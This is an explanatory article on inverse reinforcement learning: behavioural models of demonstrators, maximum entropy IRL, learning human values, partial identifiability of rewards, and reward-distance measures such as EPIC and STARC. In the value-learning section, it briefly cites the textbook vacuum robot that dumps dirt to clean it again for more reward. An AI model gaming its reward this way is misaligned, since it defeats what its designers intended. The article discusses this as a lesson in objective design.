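# Inverse reinforcement learning and what a learned reward function reveals

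## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and why was it proposed for learning human values?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. The input is a record of what a person, animal or machine did, plus a description of its surroundings. The output is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state, action or transition so that an agent seeking a high total would behave much as the record shows. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction; a designer supplies the reward function, and the algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well on it.

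*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes applications that include helicopter aerobatics, predicting taxi routes, and robots that avoid bumping into pedestrians. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the inverse reinforcement learning problem in 1998 and became the best-known advocate of a broader use for it, in which machines learn what people value by watching what they do. That proposal depends on whether an inferred reward function captures what a person wants or only summarizes what they did.

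### States, actions and reward

Both kinds of reinforcement learning usually describe the world as a Markov decision process. Arora and Doshi's example is a car merging from a ramp into congested traffic. The state $s$ is the position and speed of the cars at one moment. The action $a$ is what the driver does next, such as braking or accelerating. The dynamics $T(s' \mid s,a)$ give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The outcome is uncertain because the driver in the next lane may or may not make room. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

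The reward function $R(s,a,s')$ scores each step. One could give the merging driver +1 for an action that brings the two cars' speeds closer together near the junction and −1 for an action that drives them apart. Arora and Doshi, who offer this rule, point out that it covers matching the speed of the traffic but not keeping a safe distance from the cars in front and behind. The designer would have to give each added consideration its own number and balance these numbers against one another.

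A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.29. The discounted total along a whole drive is the return:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that says which action the driver takes, or with what probability, in each state. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ onwards under that policy. The Q-function does the same for a single choice, the return from taking action $a$ now and following $\pi$ afterwards:

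$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\right]$$

Accelerating into a narrow gap may earn a good reward at this step but still have a low Q-value, because it often leads to states from which a collision is hard to avoid. $Q^*$ is the Q-function of the best possible policy, and an optimal driver always picks an action with the highest $Q^*$ value.

### The inverse problem

In the inverse problem, the reward function $R$ is unknown. We are given the dynamics and a set of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions recorded from a demonstrator, and we want to find the reward function that best explains the trajectories. In the merging example, recordings of earlier cars on the same ramp would reveal how a typical driver trades speed against safety.

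Economists had long inferred preferences from choices, an approach called revealed preference, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) relates IRL to that tradition. IRL applies the idea to long sequences of decisions, in which an action may make sense only because of something it leads to much later. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (Russell, 1998) stated the problem for machine learning as determining the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of its physical environment. One use Russell had in mind was building computational models of human and animal behaviour, since nobody can write down an animal's reward function by hand.

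The first algorithms followed two years later. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes the function that is zero everywhere, since every policy then earns the same reward, so they needed a further rule for choosing among the functions. Their rule favours reward functions that give a large total gap in value, summed over all states, between the observed action and the next-best one. It also favours small rewards.

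Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the problem more tractable by assuming that reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$. For a driver, the features $\phi$ might be speed, distance to the next car and whether the car is changing lanes; only the weights $w$ are unknown. The value of a policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy. A policy with the same feature totals as the demonstrator therefore earns the same return, whatever the true weights are. This allowed Abbeel and Ng to guarantee performance close to the expert's "even though we may never recover the expert's reward function". Because the method can produce a car that drives as well as the demonstrator while learning the wrong weights, good driving does not show that the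 learned weights reflect what the driver cares about.

### Three models of the demonstrator

Any algorithm that infers reward from behaviour must assume something about how reward produces behaviour. This assumption is called the behavioural model, and Skalse and Abate find that most current IRL algorithms use one of three such models.

The oldest assumption about the demonstrator is optimality, meaning that they take only actions that maximise $Q^*(s,a)$. Ng and Russell built their algorithms on it. The assumption is brittle when applied to people. If a driver misses one exit, that action is suboptimal under the true reward function, so a strict reading of the model would reject that function.

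Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes and makes costly ones rare:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta Q^*(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta Q^*(s,a')\right)}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. If waiting for the next gap has a Q-value of 10 and squeezing into this one has a Q-value of 9, a driver with $\beta = 1$ waits 73% of the time and a driver with $\beta = 3$ waits about 95% of the time. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the two actions become equally likely. Ramachandran and Amir used this model in 2007 for Bayesian IRL, which assigns a probability to every candidate reward function and updates it with each observed action.

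The last of the three is maximum causal entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution spreads over its options, and here the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\right)\right]$$

$H$ is the entropy of the action choice in a state, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus. The best policy under this objective has the same exponential form as before, with $1/\alpha$ in the place of $\beta$ and with a "soft" Q-function in the place of $Q^*$:

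$$Q^S(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q^S(s',a')/\alpha\right)\right]$$

A Boltzmann-rational driver rates each action as if he will make every later decision perfectly, and then errs again at the next junction. The soft Q-function instead accounts for this later randomness. With $\alpha = 1$, a state that offers two actions worth 10 each has a soft value of about 10.69, while a state with a single action worth 10 has a soft value of 10, so the modelled demonstrator favours states with several good ways to continue. Skalse and Abate use a choice between two train journeys to illustrate why this could fit people. One journey is direct, and the other is slightly faster if the traveller catches every connection but slower if he misses one. A perfect planner might take the connections, but a person who knows that he sometimes slips up has reason to take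 the direct train.

All three formulas simplify a complicated relationship. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how human preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

### Maximum entropy IRL, step by step

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced the entropy idea to the field in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They started from Abbeel and Ng's feature matching and noted that it is ambiguous, because many different mixtures of behaviour have the same feature totals when a demonstrator is imperfect. They resolved this by choosing the probability distribution over paths that has the highest entropy among those matching the observed totals, because it adds no preference that the data do not require.

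In an environment without randomness that distribution has a simple form. Write $\zeta$ for a path, $f_\zeta$ for its feature totals and $\theta$ for the reward weights. Then

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of the same exponential over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a better path is exponentially more likely than a worse one.

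To fit the weights, one looks for the $\theta$ that makes the recorded paths most probable. The logarithm of a path's probability is $\theta \cdot f_\zeta - \log Z(\theta)$. Differentiating the first term gives the path's own features, and differentiating $\log Z(\theta)$ gives the average features of all paths, weighted by their probability under the current $\theta$. Averaged over the demonstrations, the gradient is

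$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde{f} - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta$$

or observed features minus expected features. If the demonstrator made fewer left turns than the current weights predict, the weight on left turns goes down. The whole procedure is a loop:

1. Start with any weights.
2. Compute how an agent with those weights would behave.
3. Add up the features which that behaviour would accumulate.
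4. Compare them with the features in the demonstrations and move each weight in the direction of the difference.
5. Repeat until the difference is negligible.

For example, a driver has two routes home, identical except that the first has a left turn, and takes the first on 3 days out of 10. The reward function has one feature, the left turn, whose weight $\theta$ starts at 0, so the model predicts a left turn on half of the days. The observed frequency minus the predicted frequency is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the weight falls. It stops falling when the predicted frequency, $e^\theta/(1+e^\theta)$, equals 0.3, at $\theta \approx -0.85$. The learned reward function then assigns a left turn a reward of −0.85.

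The number of paths through a real road network grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can list them all. Ziebart and colleagues used two passes instead. The backward pass starts from the end states and computes, for each state and action, the total weight of all the paths that continue from there. Dividing an action's weight by its state's weight gives the probability of that action. The forward pass starts from the initial state and uses these probabilities to compute how often the agent would visit each state. Multiplying each state's visit frequency by its features and summing over states gives the expected totals for step 3.

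They tested the method on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, which covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The map had over 300,000 road segments as states, and 22 features described a route by its miles of each type of road and its number of each type of turn. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the remaining 7,403 from origin and destination. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% for a model that always chose the fastest route and 77.3% for a model with Boltzmann-rational choices at each junction. The prediction matched at least 90% of the distance for 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest-route model. These figures measure how well the learned weights predict driving, but not whether the drivers cared about the features being weighted. There was no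 independent record of the drivers' wishes to check that.

The 2008 method handles randomness only approximately, and *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains how the approximation fails. The method weights each path by the exponential of its reward times the probability of the chance events along it, as though the driver could partly choose how those events turn out. If a shortcut gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise, and a safe road always gives 5, the lucky path has weight $0.1 \times e^{10} \approx 2203$ and the safe road $e^5 \approx 148$. The model therefore predicts that drivers will prefer the shortcut by about 15 to 1, although its average reward is −8. Causal entropy, which Ziebart introduced in later work, fixes this by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given what the agent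 knows at the time. The loop is the same, except that step 2 now computes the soft Q-function given above.

The same loop can fit a neural network instead of a weighted sum of features. Gleave and Toyer note that the feature-matching justification no longer applies in that case, though the method still seems to work well in practice. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends the maximum entropy principle to very large populations of interacting agents, again to choose among the many explanations that fit the observed behavior.

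### Why learn a reward instead of copying the behaviour

Behaviour cloning is a much simpler way to use demonstrations. It trains a model to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, without using a reward function. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, trace it to ALVINN, a 1988 self-driving system that mimicked human steering. IRL takes far more computation because each iteration requires solving a planning problem, so its advocates needed reasons to use it instead.

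One reason to learn a reward function rather than copy a policy is that a reward function is compact. In the Pittsburgh study, a short list of road and turn penalties applied to every segment of the map and every destination. A copied policy would need a separate instruction for each combination of segment and destination.

Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the argument that a reward function also transfers better than a policy, because even a small change in the dynamics can make the old policy useless while the goal stays the same. If a city closes a bridge, for example, a policy copied from a driver still steers towards it, while a planner using the learned reward function looks for the next-best route. This argument depends on the strong assumption that the learned reward function matches the driver's real one and does not itself depend on the old map.

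The third reason matters most for AI safety. An agent that imitates a person can at best match them, but one that knows what the person was trying to achieve, and plans better, could achieve more of it. The Pittsburgh drivers traded off time, effort and fuel with imperfect knowledge of the traffic. A machine that made the same trade-off with better information could find routes they would have preferred to their own. But this requires a reward function that separates the drivers' aims from their errors. Feature matching doesn't help with this, because it guarantees only that the learner will do as well as the demonstrator.

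### Learning what people value

Russell's case for using inverse reinforcement learning to learn human values starts from the failure of objectives that people write by hand. A standard example, from his textbook with Peter Norvig, is a vacuum-cleaning robot that receives reward for each piece of dirt it cleans up. The designer wanted a clean floor, but the robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. For a more capable machine with wider duties, the list of things to specify has no obvious end. Russell has given the example of a household robot that should know, without being told, not to cook the family's cat. Few people would think to list such values, but they reveal them constantly in how they live. He therefore proposed that machines should infer the objective from human behavior.

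One attraction of IRL is the amount of data it could learn from. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, in an essay on IRL with a mis-specified model, count any record of human behaviour as a potential source, from the trillions of data points in Facebook's logs to videos, history books and novels. Ordinary supervised learning needs people to label examples for each task, whereas these records already exist. But Steinhardt and Evans show that most of this material is unsuitable as it stands, because IRL needs states, actions and dynamics. A recording of someone parking a car can supply the states and actions, and a simulator can supply the dynamics. A film of two pilots in a cockpit, however, skips forward in time, shows little of the aircraft's condition and does not mark which movements were actions. Computer logs come in a better form, but they contain little about people who rarely use a computer,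 or about anything people do away from one.

How good the inferred values must be depends on what the machine will do with them. Researchers distinguish between ambitious and narrow value learning. Ambitious value learning tries to learn a utility function (a score for whole courses of events, which here works like a reward function) that captures what humans care about so completely that a powerful system could maximise it without limit and people would be happy with the result. Narrow value learning tries to learn the goals for a bounded task, such as how a person wants her car parked or which of her emails need an answer today. A narrow system doesn't need to know what its user wants from life, and the user can correct it or switch it off when it gets something wrong.

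In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah (2018) treats ambitious value learning as an attempt to define good behaviour for an AI system, leaving aside how to compute it. He assumes unlimited computing power and data, including the ability to place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of how she got there, and watch what she does. With these assumptions he sets aside several practical dangers, such as a system acting on its utility function before it has finished learning, or the function becoming invalid when circumstances change. Shah still says, in the discussion below his essay, that he considers ambitious value learning difficult and probably the wrong target. It is difficult partly because it has to cover questions on which people are themselves unsure. One example, from a passage quoted in a discussion of Paul Christiano's *The easy goal inference problem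 is still hard*, is how to balance our own welfare against that of others, where our answers to simple questions are often inconsistent. Christiano himself objects that even with a complete record of what a person would do in every situation, we would still have to tell her wishes from her mistakes. Russell and others later recast the problem as an assistance game, in which the person and the machine work together towards a goal that only the person knows.

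Only the narrow project can rely on imitation. Skalse and Abate make a corresponding distinction between two uses of a learned reward function. A reward function used for imitation need not match the demonstrator's true intentions as long as it helps produce good behaviour, but one used to learn someone's preferences has to capture those intentions as faithfully as possible. Suppose Pittsburgh taxi drivers avoided left turns only because the left turns in the data happened to be on streets with bad surfaces. A company could still use the learned penalty for left turns to predict taxi routes on the same streets without losing accuracy. But a city that spent money removing left turns, believing that drivers disliked them, would have misread the drivers and left the bad surfaces unrepaired.

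## How many reward functions fit the same behaviour?

The city in that example could misread its drivers because infinitely many reward functions fit any record of behaviour, and more data from the same streets can't narrow them down to one. The data determine only a set of reward functions, a condition researchers call partial identifiability. This set can be described exactly for each of the standard behavioural models, and from that description we can work out which parts of a learned reward function depend on the demonstrator and which are arbitrary.

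If the model assumes an optimal demonstrator, every constant reward function fits the behaviour, including the all-zero function that Ng and Russell had to work around in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that no series of observations can rule out a constant function. An agent with a constant reward is indifferent and may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent that wants to reach the airport. An algorithm that always recognised indifference would therefore misjudge some agents with real goals.

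The Boltzmann model rules out indifference, because under that model an indifferent driver would take every available action equally often, and this driver heads for the airport most of the time. Many other reward functions still fit the driver's behaviour.

### Three ways to change the reward and keep the behaviour

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number, $R' = cR$. All returns grow by the factor $c$, so the best policy stays the best. Amin and Singh compare this to paying someone in cents instead of dollars. But scaling does change the behaviour of a noisy demonstrator. A Boltzmann-rational driver who picks the better of two actions 73% of the time picks it 88% of the time if we double the rewards, just as if we had doubled $\beta$. An observer can therefore work out the scale of the rewards, but only if they know $\beta$.

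Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, assigns an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state and adds a difference of potentials to each reward:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

It works like a loan. An agent that enters a state with a potential of 5 receives $5\gamma$ and pays back 5 when it leaves, one step later, when rewards count for less by exactly the factor $\gamma$. Over a whole path the added terms cancel in pairs:

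$$\left[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right] + \gamma\left[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\right] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Only the starting state's potential remains, and the agent cannot influence where it starts. Every policy's return therefore falls by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The Q-values of all actions in a state $s$ also fall by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$. Since a Boltzmann-rational agent responds only to differences between Q-values, its choice probabilities don't change either. The same is true of a maximum causal entropy agent, because shaping doesn't affect the entropy bonus.

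Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a potential of $c/(\gamma-1)$ in every state adds exactly $c$ to each step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a potential of −10 everywhere adds 1.

Next-state redistribution concerns actions with uncertain outcomes. It moves reward among the possible next states of an action while keeping the average:

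$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[R'(s,a,s')\right] = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[R(s,a,s')\right]$$

The agent chooses an action but not its outcome, so only the average reward over the possible outcomes enters the Q-value. If an action leads to one state 80% of the time and to another 20% of the time, rewards of 1 and 0 have the same average as rewards of 0 and 4. Outcomes with probability zero don't count towards the average, so their rewards can be any number.

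### The agent in the corridor

Suppose a corridor has three states, A, B and G. The action "right" moves the agent from A to B and from B to G, and any other action leaves it where it is. Reaching G ends the task. The discount factor is 0.9, and the true reward is 1 for entering G and 0 otherwise. We then assign a potential of 5 to B and 0 to the other two states.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward | $Q^*$, true | $Q^*$, shaped |
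|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in A | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| A to B | 0 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wait in B | 0 | −0.5 | 0.9 | −4.1 |
| B to G | 1 | −4 | 1 | −4 |

An agent that maximises the shaped rewards walks straight through B to G, although someone who read only those rewards would think that it loves B and hates G. Once it is in B, it has already collected the 4.5, and it can either lose 4 now by moving to G or lose 0.5 at every step forever by staying, a discounted total of 5. The difference in value between the two actions is 0.1 in B and 0.09 in A under both reward functions. The return for the whole walk from A is also the same, since $4.5 - 0.9 \times 4 = 0.9$.

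Any other number would work in place of 5. A potential of 5,000 in B would give a reward of 4,500 for entering B and −4,999 for entering G, with the same behaviour.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, require the potential of a terminal state to be zero, because the agent never leaves that state and so the potential added on entry is never subtracted. If G had a potential of −20, entering it would earn $1 - 18 = -17$, and the agent would do better to wait in B forever. For the same reason, adding a constant to the reward is harmless only in tasks that never end. If every step in the corridor earned 2 more, staying in B forever would be worth 20, while entering G would earn only 3.

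A slippery floor illustrates redistribution. Suppose "right" in B reaches G only 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent in B, so the action earns 0.8 on average. A second reward function could give nothing for reaching G and 4 for slipping, which also averages 0.8. The two functions produce the same behaviour on this floor, although the second appears to describe an agent that wants to slip.

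### What each kind of demonstrator reveals

Skalse and Abate prove that shaping and redistribution account for all the ambiguity in two of the three standard models, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy. In both models, the demonstrator behaves identically under two reward functions if and only if these transformations can turn one into the other. These results assume that the observer knows $\beta$ (or the entropy weight $\alpha$), the dynamics and the discount factor.

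We can see why by running the Boltzmann formula backwards. Dividing the probabilities of two actions and taking the logarithm gives

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = \beta\left(Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,a')\right)$$

With $\beta = 10$, the agent in B goes right 73% of the time and waits 27% of the time, from which we recover the gap of 0.1. We can use behaviour in this way to find the difference in Q-value between any two actions in the same state, but not the overall level of the Q-values in that state, which is the potential. We also can't find how an action's reward is divided among its outcomes, because a Q-value is already an average over them.

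Behaviour leaves most of the reward function undetermined. In an environment with 32 states and 4 actions, a reward function has $32 \times 4 \times 32 = 4{,}096$ entries. A policy has only 96 free numbers, three probabilities in each state, because the fourth follows from the others. The remaining 4,000 dimensions of the reward function consist of 32 potentials and 3,968 ways of moving reward among next states.

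An optimal demonstrator reveals less. For this model Skalse and Abate describe the ambiguity as follows. Pick any new value $\psi(s)$ for each state, then choose any rewards that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\psi(s')\right] \le \psi(s)$$

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. A bad action has to fall short of $\psi(s)$, but by any amount. In the corridor, suppose that waiting in B earns −3 instead of 0. The best policy is still to go right twice. It is still the best if waiting in B earns 0.05, because the agent gives up more by delaying its arrival than it collects. But an agent with the first reward function would rather be stuck in A than in B, and an agent with the second would rather be stuck in B. An optimal demonstrator never waits, so an observer has no way to tell these agents apart. A Boltzmann-rational one with $\beta = 10$ would wait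 in B about 38% of the time under the second function and practically never under the first. In this respect mistakes are useful, provided that the observer has the right model of how they arise.

Skalse and Abate show that the example is typical. In every environment except those with one state and two actions, some reward functions have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently. An observer cannot be certain even of the set of optimal policies unless the demonstrator sometimes takes every action tied for best. If he always breaks ties the same way, the observer cannot tell whether an action he never takes is equally good or worse.

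Real data consist of trajectories, which may not cover the whole policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues find that this makes little difference for the two noisy models, because such demonstrators eventually try every action, and the only extra ambiguity is in the rewards of unreachable transitions. But an optimal demonstrator may never visit large parts of the environment. If B had a side door leading to a room that he never enters, the rewards in that room could be almost anything, as long as they don't make it worth going in.

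### When the ambiguity does no harm

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the learned reward function is used. Skalse and Abate prove that, in a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ only by potential shaping, next-state redistribution and positive scaling. Shaping and redistribution are also the only ambiguities that the two noisy models leave. With enough data from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the learned reward function therefore ranks every policy as the true one does. In the corridor, planning with the shaped rewards gives the same plan as planning with the unshaped ones.

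The guarantee holds only for the dynamics and discount factor used during learning. It also requires a correct model of how the demonstrator chooses actions. If the demonstrator has unknown biases, there is a further ambiguity, because different combinations of rewards and biases can explain the same behaviour.

The guarantee is weaker with an optimal demonstrator because it covers only the best policies. That is enough for a planner that always finds the best policy, but Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues note that practical reinforcement learning algorithms often don't, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking of policies. For example, an algorithm that had learned to reach B but not to leave it would be a partial success under the reward function with 0.05 for waiting, but a severe failure under the one with −3.

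Other kinds of data can remove some of the ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues also analyse comparisons, in which a person looks at two fragments of behaviour and picks the better one. Unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition exactly if the person's errors follow the Boltzmann formula and the fragments can be as short as a single step or even empty. For example, a person asked to compare "step from B to G" with "nothing happens" would usually choose the step under the true reward of 1 and reject it under the shaped reward of −4. A person who never errs provides less information, because their answers show only which fragment is better, while the frequency of errors also shows by how much. Real errors are unlikely to follow the formula exactly, so this result is best read as an upper limit on what comparisons can achieve.

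### Ambiguity that more experiments can remove

Amin and Singh looked for a way to reduce the ambiguity using behaviour alone. They studied an optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state, and let the observer choose the environments in which the agent acts. They call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in every possible environment, and they separate the ambiguity between equivalent reward functions from the ambiguity between those that are not equivalent.

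Representational ambiguity is the ambiguity that no experiment can remove. In their setting, it arises because scaling a reward function or adding a constant to it doesn't change the behaviour, and because a constant reward function fits any behaviour. They regard most of it as superficial. For four states, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) express the same incentives in different units, so reward functions can by convention be rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

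Experimental ambiguity arises when two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in one environment but would lead to different behaviour in another. Amin and Singh illustrate it with a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y on the way. By moving the walls, the experimenter finds that the agent does value y, and that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

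An experimenter who can set the dynamics freely needs surprisingly few environments. The procedure that Amin and Singh propose has two stages:

1. Arrange the states in pairs and let the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state of the pair. Where it settles shows which of the two has the higher reward. Repeat with the winners until one state remains, then find the worst state in the same way.
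2. In each remaining state, offer the agent a choice between staying there for good and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. Adjust $\alpha$ by repeated halving until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at $\alpha = 0.3$, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Each experiment involves every state, so the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 1,000 states and a precision of 0.001, about 30 experiments are enough.

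Nobody has this much control over the surroundings of a person or even a mouse. Amin and Singh therefore also simulated an experimenter who could only add walls to a grid of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had 1 and the rest had 0. On average, the best method that used a single maze still got at least one square's reward wrong by more than 5 points.

Their reward functions are simpler than those of Skalse and Abate, which may depend on the whole transition from one state to the next, and the division changes in that richer setting. Potential shaping preserves optimal policies under all dynamics, so it belongs with the representational ambiguity. Even unlimited experiments with an optimal agent could not rule out the corridor's 4.5 and −4. Redistribution depends on the transition probabilities of one environment. On a dry floor, where "right" always works, the agent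 that supposedly enjoys slipping would have no reason to leave B, while the agent that wants to reach G would still go to G.

### Measuring how far apart two reward functions are

When researchers test an IRL algorithm on a problem with a known reward function, they can't measure how close the algorithm came by subtracting the two functions entry by entry. Multiplying the true corridor reward by 1,000 produces a large difference, even though both versions rank all behaviours the same way. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for entering G differ very little but lead to opposite behaviour.

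A common way to evaluate a learned reward function is to train a new agent on it and watch what the agent does. Gleave and colleagues object that a failure may come from the training rather than the reward, and that a success may be luck. Suppose a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. A reward function that ranks tea first but puts water above coffee will still pass the test whenever tea is available.

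They proposed a direct measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Its first step replaces each reward function with a standard version in which any shaping cancels out:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\left(m(s') - \bar{m}\right)$$

Here $m(s)$ is the average reward for a step out of $s$ when the action and the next state are drawn at random, independently of each other, and $\bar{m}$ is the average of $m$ over all states. Raising the potential of $s$ lowers both the reward for leaving $s$ and the average $m(s)$ that the formula subtracts, so the effects cancel. The potential of $s'$ cancels in a similar way. In the corridor, with every state and action equally likely, the true reward of 1 for entering G and the shaped reward of −4 both become 0.47. The true reward of 0 for moving from A to B and the shaped reward of 4.5 both become −0.23.

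The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised functions over a sample of transitions and converts it to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which runs from 0 to 1. Correlation ignores scale, so two functions that differ only by scaling and shaping have a distance of 0. Such a measure is a pseudometric rather than a metric because two different functions can have a distance of 0, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains.

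Gleave and colleagues used EPIC to measure how far learned reward functions were from the true reward in a maze where a point has to move around a wall. Fitting the reward to labelled examples gave a distance of 0.04, and learning from comparisons gave 0.07. Two versions of adversarial IRL, a neural-network method that trains a policy and a reward function together, gave 0.57 and 0.78. New agents trained on the first two rewards scored about −5.5, close to the −5.2 of an agent trained on the true reward, while those trained on the IRL rewards scored −27 and −31. Yet the policies trained jointly with the IRL rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, so the IRL rewards would have looked excellent if judged by those policies.

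EPIC depends on which transitions are sampled. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function that was correct everywhere except at one remote spot, where the reward was higher than at the real goal. With transitions from random movement, which rarely reaches that spot, the distance was 0.02. When they mixed in transitions from an expert, it rose to 0.40. EPIC also evaluates rewards for transitions that cannot happen. Wulfe and colleagues, in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), object that a learned reward function is not trained on such transitions and may give them meaningless values. Their measure, DARD, uses the real dynamics when it removes shaping, but they did not prove any link between the DARD distance and the reward an agent would lose.

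Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, supplied that link with a family of measures whose name stands for Standardised Reward Comparison. A STARC distance takes three steps. The first removes both shaping and redistribution. One way to do this is to choose some policy $\pi$, no matter which, and to replace the reward of each action with the amount by which the action beats that policy:

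$$c(R)(s,a,s') = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Shaping lowers both terms by $\Phi(s)$, and redistribution changes neither. The second step divides the result by its length, which removes scale. The third step measures the ordinary distance between the two results and halves it to give a value between 0 and 1.

If $\pi$ is "always go right", the formula turns both corridor functions into the same values: 0 for each step to the right, −0.09 for waiting in A and −0.1 for waiting in B, so their STARC distance is 0. The function that gives 0.05 for waiting in B is 0.16 from them, the one that gives −3 is 0.34 away, and a function with all the signs reversed is 1 away.

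The distance is useful because of its connection with regret, the true reward that one loses by following the wrong policy. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy under the true reward $R_1$, and suppose that someone switches from policy $\pi_1$ to policy $\pi_2$ because a learned reward $R_2$ ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high. Then

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right) \cdot d(R_1,R_2)$$

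for some constant $U$. The loss, as a share of everything there is to win or lose, cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the distance. There is also a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant $L$: for any two reward functions, some switch that $R_2$ permits costs at least that much. A small distance is thus both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. But the constants depend on the environment, so a distance of 0.1 does not mean a loss of 10%.

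EPIC has no lower bound, and its upper bound compares the loss with the size of the reward function instead of the range of achievable returns, which can be far smaller. EPIC also assigns a positive distance to the two functions on the slippery floor, although they rank all policies the same way there. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues count this against EPIC, but it is an advantage for someone who plans to use the reward on a dry floor, where the two functions rank policies differently. That person could also compute STARC with the new environment's dynamics, if they are available.

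In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance. In larger environments, researchers can only estimate the distance from samples, and the estimates can be poor. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, when the correct answer is 0. The estimates still put five reward functions in the right order, so for now they are better suited to ranking candidates than to confirming that one is accurate.

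### Reading a learned reward function

A single entry in a reward function means little by itself, and standardising the function first doesn't fully solve this. If we apply the STARC formula to the corridor with the policy "always wait" instead of "always go right", we get a reward of 1 for entering G and 0 for everything else. With "always go right", we got small penalties for waiting and nothing for G. One function seems to describe an agent that likes G, and the other an agent that dislikes time spent elsewhere. Both rank all policies the same way, which puts them in the same equivalence class, so we cannot use behaviour in the corridor to choose between them.

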